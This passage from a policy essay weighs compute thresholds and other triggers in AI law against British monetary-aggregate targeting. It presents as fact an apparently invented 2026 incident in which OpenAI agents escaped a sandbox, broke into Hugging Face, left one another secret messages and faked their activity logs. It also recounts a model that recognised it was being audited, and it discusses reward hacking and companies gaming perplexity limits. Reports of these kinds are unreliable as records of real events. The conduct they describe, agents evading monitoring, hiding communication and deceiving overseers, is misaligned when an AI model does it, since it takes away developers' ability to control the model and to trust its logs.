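- whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover it
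- how simple the definition is to apply
- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the result

The last three favour training compute, which a developer can estimate in advance and a cloud company can partly confirm. None of the five concerns how well the definition picks out dangerous models, which is covered only by the general instruction to reflect technological developments and the scientific literature. The statute also says the definition should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Because that frontier moves, the department will find it hard to recommend 10^26 year after year.

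The department stopped accepting public comments at the end of May 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in came to light in July and before Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its models that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. The department must assess recent evidence and can still take both events into account.

Its recommendations do not change the definitions by themselves. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Lawmakers removed this power to address opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that September. In the same set of changes, they raised the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement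 for independent audits starting in 2030. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) describes the law as weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

A reasonable argument for removing the power was that the Attorney General enforces SB 53, so one office would have decided both whom the law covered and whom to sue. Lawmakers did delegate a smaller decision to the Office of Emergency Services, which may designate by regulation federal incident-reporting rules that are at least roughly as strict as California's, according to the text published by the legal database Counsel Stack.

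Unless someone has been delegated the power to change a definition, changing it takes a new law. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that California bills ordinarily take effect the following January. To take effect sooner, a bill usually needs to be part of the budget or have an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote. If the Legislature acts in 2027 on the department's first report, the new definition will probably apply from January 2028, 19 months after the department stopped taking comments. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it will fall to about a fifth of its starting level over those 19 months.

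### New York's amendments

New York's lawmakers rewrote their definition before any developer had to comply with it. The first version of the RAISE Act combined the threshold of 10^26 operations with a minimum of $100 million in computing costs, and also covered models distilled from larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 removed the cost test and the coverage of distilled models, and adopted California's wording.

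Removing distilled models narrowed the law and left the gap that distillation creates, while removing the cost test widened the law, by more each year as computing gets cheaper. A run of 10^26 operations cost very roughly $100 million in 2024, so the compute and cost tests then roughly coincided. If the same money buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, $100 million will pay for about 2.2 × 10^26 operations in 2027, and the cost test would have exempted every model between 10^26 and that figure.

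New York gained a definition that a company operating in several states can apply once, but gave up a provision that might have shown whether a law can handle distillation in practice. California, New York and Illinois now all use 10^26, so if that number proves wrong, each legislature will have to correct it separately.

### The dispute in Washington

Congress could replace all three definitions or keep them. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives, uses the states' threshold of 10^26. Anthropic wrote a rival bill and circulated it in Congress in October 2026. That bill uses 10^25, the threshold Anthropic recommends for large developers.

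David Sacks, the former adviser to President Trump, attacked Anthropic's bill as soon as it became public. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes reports that in his 30 November warning about the cost to small developers, he put 10^25 at about one hundredth of the compute used for the leading models.

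His case is strongest about what happens "eventually." A training run of 10^25 operations cost about $10 million in 2024. If hardware keeps improving at the same rate, it will cost about $3.5 million in 2028, which many start-ups could pay. Whether the bill would then burden them depends on how it defines a large developer, and on whether anyone also updates that definition.

The factor of 100 is less persuasive because it measures the distance to the largest training runs rather than to the most capable models. For most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, the gap is less than tenfold. A threshold close to 10^27 would suit companies that train with a lot of compute but miss efficient competitors.

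California's Department of Technology must align its recommendations with a definition in federal law if doing so suits the purposes of SB 53. If Congress set a threshold of 10^26, the department would find it harder to recommend 10^25, even if its own evidence supported the lower number.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's reporting law had been in force for six months, but it did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the break-in. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic attributes this gap to the compute threshold, while KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes it to the law's narrow definition of an incident. Lawmakers would need to know which explanation is right before changing the threshold or the definition.

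SB 53 requires a developer to report an event only if it involves one of the developer's models above 10^26 operations and is a "critical safety incident". For models below that threshold, the law only encourages reports. An event that fails either condition need not be reported, so both explanations could be true.

The law recognises four types of critical safety incident:

| Type of incident | What else the law requires | The Hugging Face break-in |
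|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them | Death or bodily injury | Does not fit |
| A catastrophic risk comes about | Resulting harm, on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Does not fit |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit the deception | Arguable |

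Shortly after the break-in, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the conditions for the fourth type in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had only used every available means to complete their task, since nobody had yet reported whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. Later evidence makes deception more likely. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the evaluation group METR found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

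SB 53 excludes only deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit, which is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking skill, so Arnold and Llerena think the break-in arguably meets this part of the test.

The hardest condition to meet is a materially increased catastrophic risk. The break-in caused limited financial harm and no injuries, and Arnold and Llerena consider it remote from the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage in the statute. One could reply that agents able to escape a closed test environment and attack another company have shown an ability that makes a catastrophe more likely. Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a developer must settle such questions before it reports, when reports are meant to give the state the information needed to settle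 them.

State officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. "Threshold" could refer to compute or severity, but a spokesperson for the office later explained that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This explanation concerns the type of incident, not how much compute OpenAI used.

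On the state's reading, the definition of an incident was therefore enough to exclude the break-in from SB 53. The compute threshold may have excluded it too, but nobody has shown that it did, and it could not have if even one of the models involved was above it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and McCandlish acknowledges that Anthropic does not know other developers' training totals. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2025 that outside analysts placed some OpenAI models above 10^26, which counts against McCandlish's explanation, though such estimates turned out to be too high for Anthropic's models.

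Officials would presumably have reached the same conclusion with a threshold of 10^25 and the same four types of incident. Lawmakers had limited some of those types to cases of actual harm in September 2025, in the same round of amendments that removed the Attorney General's power.

After the break-in, a spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom defended SB 53, saying it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the yearly recommendations cover only the three definitions that determine which models and developers count as frontier. The definition of a critical safety incident, which mattered more in this case, has no regular review.

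### The California review of November 2026

California reviewed it anyway, through an executive order. OpenAI had asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). On 18 September, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which cited AI agents' defeat of companies' security protocols among its reasons and gave state agencies about two months to recommend changes.

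The Government Operations Agency consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services, and the state published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. In the summary by the Governor of California, the main proposals are:

- baseline standards, set by the state, for all AI companies
- independent testing during training, development and deployment
- wider reporting of safety incidents
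- shutdown procedures that companies must have verified, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

None of these headline proposals is a new compute threshold. Wider incident reporting would address the more likely reason the law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

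The review took two months, compared with 15 months between the signing of SB 53 and the first yearly report on its definitions. It was quick because the governor ordered it after an alarming event, and a state cannot count on one each time a definition goes out of date. The review's proposals also need legislation. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office. AVERI, a non-profit that works on outside audits of AI companies, urged Newsom to call a special session or act under his existing powers instead of waiting.

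### How often to revise

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the general difficulty as an "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers who act too early may entrench policies that do not work, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. Frequent revision lets lawmakers act early and correct themselves later, but it has two drawbacks that are easy to underestimate from the British example.

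One problem is that companies cannot plan if the threshold can change without warning. Suppose a developer starts a training run of 6 × 10^25 operations in March, having checked that it is below the American threshold. If the state lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^25 in June with immediate effect, the company becomes a frontier developer halfway through the run, with duties it did not budget for. A legislature's slowness helps somewhat here, because a law that passes in September and takes effect in January gives the company a few months' warning. A regulator that can act faster could give the same protection by changing the threshold only on a fixed date each year and applying the new one only to training runs that start afterwards. Some models whose training began earlier would then escape the duties for a while, which is tolerable if the duties are mostly about disclosure, but less so if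 a model is dangerous.

The other drawback is lobbying. The Bank of England consulted widely but received 14 replies, probably because it was only deciding which figures to publish. A change in a compute threshold, by contrast, can save a company the cost of a safety framework or impose that cost on its rival. Anthropic and Sacks are already arguing over a factor of ten.

Letting an official change the definition can limit what lobbyists ask for, though it does not stop the lobbying. When a legislature reopens a statute to change one number, everything else in it is open to negotiation too. In 2025, for example, opponents of SB 53 won changes to audits, penalties and incident reports in one round. Under Article 51(3), the Commission can change the thresholds without reopening the duties that follow from them. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to adopt a similar division, in which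 the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop the definition with the private sector and update it regularly. The private sector's role calls for caution, because the companies that know most about where the frontier lies are also the ones the definition would cover.

Because the number may be wrong by a factor of five within two years, delegating the power to change it, with fixed dates and a legislative veto, seems better than passing a new statute each time. But delegation does not guarantee revision. The Commission has had such a power since 2024, and its threshold was the same two years later.

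## Replacing a single fixed measure

A government that revises a definition quickly still relies on one number. As broad money became less reliable, British ministers tried several aggregates together, then cash, then the exchange rate, and finally inflation itself. Some economists wanted to weight deposits instead of adding them up. Each approach has a rough counterpart in AI law or current proposals. No source draws these comparisons, and some fit badly.

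### Several aggregates and several criteria

In March 1982 the government set the same target range for M1, £M3 and PSL2, and said it would also take account of the exchange rate. The next year £M3 stayed within its range, but M1 and PSL2 grew too fast. Ministers could present the year as a success or a failure depending on which aggregate they stressed, so three targets constrained them less than one would have.

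The three aggregates also shared many deposits, so a change in how people used those deposits could distort more than one of them.

Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model as carrying systemic risk: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, results on capability tests, reach among businesses (presumed high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU) and the number of registered end users. The first three overlap heavily, because parameters and data largely determine training compute. A laboratory with unusually efficient methods may produce a capable model that ranks low on all three. Tests could reveal that model's abilities, but their results come late, as do user numbers.

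How a law combines its tests also matters. Suppose each of two tests misses 20 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly covers 10 per cent of harmless ones, and that their errors are unrelated.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 20% | 10% |
| Failing either test is enough | 4% | 19% |
| A model must fail both | 36% | 1% |

European law is closer to the second row, since the Commission can use other evidence to add a model that falls below the compute threshold. The American state laws are closer to the third, since most of their duties apply only if the model is above 10^26 operations and the developer has high revenue. If two tests misclassify the same models, as compute and parameter counts probably do, adding the second test changes much less than the table indicates.

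### Cash and company revenue

In 1984 the government added a target for M0, which consisted almost entirely of notes and coin. People hold cash mainly to spend, and because it pays no interest, competition for savings hardly affected M0. But people withdraw more cash when they are already spending more, so M0 was better at confirming a boom than at predicting one. It stayed within or close to its target ranges while the boom of the late 1980s was building. In the mid-1990s it erred the other way, growing faster than its range of 0 to 4 per cent for several years while inflation stayed low. This happened because interest rates had fallen, so people gave up less interest by holding cash.

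A developer's revenue has some of the same strengths and weaknesses. Accountants already check it, and a better training method does not reduce it. But a company may build something dangerous long before it sells much. Under SB 53's $500 million revenue test, a laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors but has no product does not need a safety framework, however much compute its models take, while a supermarket chain with $20 billion in sales needs one if it trains a single model just above the compute threshold.

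Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) that the law should mainly regulate companies rather than models. A trigger such as annual spending on AI research would cover a laboratory with no product, and the duties could extend to models that it uses only internally. The trigger would still miss a small company that reached the frontier cheaply, which is also the main weakness of a compute threshold.

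A regulator could also look at how a company uses its computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their chip-hours, classify them by purpose and publish each purpose's share of the total, perhaps every two weeks. In one of their examples, research that improves capabilities takes 66 per cent of a company's compute, and a slowdown would cut this to 20 per cent. This measure would include compute used for failed experiments and the search for better algorithms, which a threshold for single training runs leaves out.

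Dean and Larsen admit that it is hard to define precisely which research improves capabilities. They would count any work that does, even if it also improves safety. They think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. The Bank of England had similar trouble distinguishing savings from money that people were about to spend.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* combines compute allocation with measures of how much AI research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents' actions. The company has published a first set of figures and plans to let outside evaluators verify them. The three indicators overlap less than M1 and £M3 did, since a company could improve its oversight without changing how it allocates compute.

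### The exchange rate and definitions that move with the frontier

For about a year from March 1987, Nigel Lawson kept the pound just below three Deutschmarks. Britain formally joined Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism in October 1990, at a central rate of 2.95 marks. The aim was to borrow the credibility of a low-inflation country. Markets quoted the exchange rate all day, and targeting it did not require a definition of money.

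A fixed exchange rate ties a country's interest rates to conditions in the country whose currency it follows. After reunification, Germany kept its rates high to control inflation. Britain was in recession and needed lower rates, but cutting them would have pushed the pound down. On 16 September 1992, after heavy selling of the pound, the government took Britain out of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism.

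A legal definition that refers to the most capable models is also tied to something outside the regulator's control. European law defines systemic risk this way, and Kumar and Manning suggest a similar rule for compute, with the threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run. Either would keep up with progress without an amendment. But both would pick out the leading models whether or not they are safe. If the leading models all became dangerous and then improved further, last year's models could drop out of the definition while remaining just as dangerous.

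The frontier is also much harder to observe than an exchange rate, because some of the best models are secret. The Chinese technology publication 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index in November 2026, while its best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. A law covering every model within five points of the best would apply to a model scoring 178 if only released models counted, but not if internal ones did too. Revealing a secret model could therefore free a competitor from regulation.

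OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman from 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal would require developers to have safeguards in place before each step up. People's abilities change slowly, so they are a steadier reference point than the AI frontier. The proposal still requires a way to measure how far a model has surpassed people, especially on tasks that no person can do.

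### Weighting deposits by their use as money

The official aggregates all gave a weight of one to each pound they included and zero to the rest. In 1980, the economist William Barnett proposed a measure with graduated weights. He observed that nobody building an index of transport would give buses and roller skates equal weight. A simple total is justified only if its components are perfect substitutes, which banknotes and two-year deposits are not.

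Barnett's method, known as Divisia money, infers how useful an asset is for payments from the interest its owner gives up by holding it. People accept no interest on cash because it is convenient. If a savings account pays almost as much as an investment that cannot be used for payments, its owner is probably holding it mostly as an investment. The cost of holding asset i for a year, per pound, is

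u_i = (R − r_i) / (1 + R)

where R is the return on the investment and r_i is the interest on the asset. Multiplying each u_i by the amount people hold gives the total cost of holding that asset, and s_i is its share of the cost of all the assets. The index then grows according to

ln M_t − ln M_(t−1) = Σ s_i × (ln m_(i,t) − ln m_(i,t−1))

where m_(i,t) is the amount of asset i in period t, and s_i is the average of its shares in the two periods.

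Suppose the investment returns 10 per cent and the public holds only two kinds of deposit.

| | Current accounts | Savings accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Amount held | £40 billion | £60 billion |
| Interest | 0% | 8% |
| Cost of holding £1 for a year | 9.1p | 1.8p |
| Total cost | £3.64 billion | £1.09 billion |
| Share of total cost | 77% | 23% |

If savings accounts grow by 20 per cent to £72 billion and current accounts do not change, the simple total rises by 12 per cent. Savings accounts have an average weight of 24.8 per cent in the Divisia index over the two periods, so it rises by only 4.6 per cent. If customers instead move £10 billion from current accounts to savings accounts, the simple total does not change, but the Divisia index falls by about 15 per cent. An index like this would have discounted much of the growth in interest-bearing deposits that made £M3 misleading in the 1980s.

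The result depends on the choice of investment. Savings accounts have a share of 14 per cent in the first period if R is 9 per cent, and 33 per cent if R is 12 per cent. Competition can also reduce an account's weight in the formula without making the account less useful. When banks began to pay good interest on cheque accounts, the formula would have given those accounts less weight, even though customers could still pay bills from them as easily as before.

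The Bank of England has published Divisia series since the 1990s, but no British government has targeted one. The evidence on how well they predict spending is encouraging but limited. *"Risky" Monetary Aggregates for the UK and US* (2017) describes a 1998 comparison of several British measures as leading indicators between 1979 and mid-1994. An index that included risky assets such as shares did better than simple totals and an ordinary Divisia index. In the 2017 paper's own tests, on data from 1998 to 2013, British households' choices were consistent with grouping unit trusts, bonds and shares with deposits. An index built this way was related to the price level.

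These tests used past data, so they are weaker evidence than a series of forecasts published in advance. They also reopen the question of which assets to include. If shares belong in the index, the boundary has moved far beyond M4, even though the index was meant to avoid an arbitrary boundary. In *How should central banks assess and communicate risks around money growth?*, presented at the Bank's workshop in March 2026, Goodman (2026) recommended money as a cross-check on other methods. His organisation publishes Divisia indices, and the data he presented were American.

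### Weighting tests of capability

An AI regulator could try to weight operations in the same way, giving more weight to an operation in reasoning training than to one in pre-training. It would need a basis for those weights, as the interest rates banks publish for each account provide for money. Nobody publishes how much capability each kind of operation adds, and estimates of effective compute are too uncertain to use instead.

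A closer counterpart is an index that weights test results. The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on the method that Ho and colleagues used to combine 38 tests, each with its own difficulty. An index is useful because, according to Epoch AI, a single test typically stops distinguishing between the best models within one to three years. The AI newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. Because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, a model cannot legitimately score much above 93 per cent, and companies have stopped reporting their results.

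A legal threshold of 85 per cent on MMLU would have covered GPT-4 and would now cover many ordinary models. A threshold on a combined index can last longer, because researchers can add harder tests without restarting the scale. But the index has no natural unit. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum compares it to IQ, where a step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as one from 85 to 100. A law could still set a threshold at a particular score, but lawmakers could not assume that each ten-point step added the same danger.

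An average score can also hide the one skill that matters. Suppose two models have the same overall score, but one is excellent at poetry and the other at designing viruses. A regulator concerned about biological weapons would want to treat them very differently. Divisia money has less of this problem, because a pound spent from a current account and a pound spent from a savings account have much the same effect on prices.

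### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring how well models predict text, a measure that falls between compute and test results. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI methods mostly draw on the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of text. He therefore wanted companies to compare their models on this measure and use the results in shared safety standards.

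For each token of a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same as a choice between two equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower loss. OpenAI reports loss under the name log-perplexity.

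Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be. He proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until people had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. According to 机器之心, he also valued perplexity because it summarises broad ability in one number, does not saturate as ordinary tests do, and can be measured before reinforcement learning, during which riskier behaviour may appear.

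The timing of such a limit is hard to predict. The evaluation group METR analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on a sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's latest internal model was at 0.732, according to 机器之心. OpenAI would take about 17 months to get from there to 0.70 at the earlier rate, or about two and a half months at the newer rate.

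Some of the change could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the series does not correct for a new method of splitting text into tokens, which OpenAI adopted between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Monetary statisticians would call this a break in series. But the new method came well before the acceleration of 2026, so it could not explain the steeper fall. The small sample of code could also have distorted the shape of the curve, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

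Comparing companies is harder still, because they can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 117. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens, its loss is 0.90 per token. If the other splits it into 180, its loss is 0.65. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this was not hard. In the example, dividing total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both models the same result, if both companies used the same text.

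### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures and responded to the proposal. He called loss an excellent research tool but said it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning, and losses can be compared only between models from the same company. The following figures, which 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's article, use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

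| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities" but not an upper one. A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is capable, but a model with a high loss may still be capable. That makes loss more useful for triggering an investigation than for deciding that a model is safe.

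The second drawback is Goodhart's law. A developer under a limit could raise its model's reported loss without making its product worse, for instance by changing the final stage of pre-training or using a different training objective. Customers do not choose models by their loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. To lower a model's score on a broad capability index, however, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model can still be very capable, but it assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite.

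Auditors would notice that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones. It may sometimes be unclear whether a company is cheating, because companies have legitimate reasons to change their training objectives or how they split text. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to manipulate than most plausible measures, unless a company sets out to sabotage it. Companies would be more tempted to cheat under a limit than under a reporting threshold, because exceeding the limit would stop them from building their next model.

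Kaplan's third objection is that companies would respond to a limit on pre-training by doing more reinforcement learning on smaller models. This resembles the banks' switch to bills under the corset. Kaplan thinks the substitute could be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores in ways its developer did not intend.

Kaplan cites as evidence an automated audit of four Claude models, in which a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better during the audit than it otherwise would. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. He also acknowledges OpenAI's opposite worry, that models with stronger pre-training can do more without writing down their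 reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

These objections apply most strongly to a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed combining perplexity with other measurements. He also acknowledged in his essay that companies are difficult to compare and that some gains come after pre-training. Kaplan would also keep loss, as an early warning, and add a capability score measured after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. The two companies mainly disagree about how much weight to give loss.

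Anthropic's preferred index is available only after reinforcement learning, by which time the company has already built the model. Anthropic also calculated the scores itself, testing its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their publicly available form. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, three points below Fable 5.2, and the difference in testing could partly explain the gap. If developers adopted such an index as a limit, someone else would have to run the tests.

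Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be worthwhile, though less useful than other ways of slowing AI. They warn that companies would keep discovering better methods while the limit held, and could use them all at once if it ended. £M3 jumped in a similar way when the corset ended. But the banks had kept doing much the same business outside the measure, whereas an AI company might not yet have built the stronger models. A temporary limit could therefore actually delay those models, which would be useful if people spent the time improving safety.

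### Targeting inflation and testing for danger

Three weeks after leaving the Exchange Rate Mechanism, Britain began to target inflation directly. In October 1992 the Chancellor, Norman Lamont, set a range of 1 to 4 per cent for the increase in retail prices excluding mortgage interest. The government still announced ranges for M0 and M4 until 1997, but only for monitoring. From 1997 the Bank of England set interest rates independently, and its governor had to write an open letter to the Chancellor whenever inflation was more than one percentage point away from the target.

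An inflation target has a great advantage over a target for £M3, because a fall in velocity does not change its meaning. If savers moved their money to a new kind of account, the Bank could let the aggregates grow and still be judged on prices. But interest rates take a year or two to have their full effect, so the Bank has to act on a forecast of inflation, and it still needs proxies, including money, to make that forecast. Published prices now regularly show whether the forecast was right.

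Direct tests of dangerous capability are the natural AI counterpart. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices simulate key steps in a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without, and testers compare how often each group succeeds. Some developers also specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. A rule based on such tests would treat a distilled model and its teacher alike if they gave the same help, however much compute each took to train.

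The results can still be hard to interpret. Suppose 4 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 8 of 20 succeed with it. The success rate has doubled, but with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance. Larger groups cost more and take longer, and the model may improve while the study is running. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's audit suggests that a model may also behave differently during a test if it recognises it as one.

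Capability tests also come late, as Heim and Koessler pointed out. By then the model can already do damage if it escapes or is stolen. A company may even be using the model for its own research before the tests are complete. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training before using a new frontier model in this way. That would leave time for testing, but the developer would still have to contain the model in the meantime.

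A capability test is more like the Bank's inflation forecast than like inflation itself, because regulators ultimately want to prevent catastrophes and the test is only a way of predicting them. The Bank can check its forecasts against a new inflation figure every month. Suppose one AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 1 in 100 chance. Their chances of getting through five years without one are 99.5 per cent and 95.1 per cent respectively, so a regulator would learn almost nothing from five safe years about which system it had approved.

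Less serious incidents provide more frequent evidence, which is one reason to require companies to report them. But a system that causes many small failures is not necessarily the one most likely to cause a large one. The Bank could also recover from a serious mistake, whereas a regulator that wrongly clears a dangerous model may discover the error only when the model causes a catastrophe. Inflation peaked in 2022 at more than five times the Bank's 2 per cent target, and after a series of interest rate rises it was back at 2 per cent in May 2024. People had lost purchasing power in the meantime, but the Bank had learned that its forecasts were wrong while it could still act.
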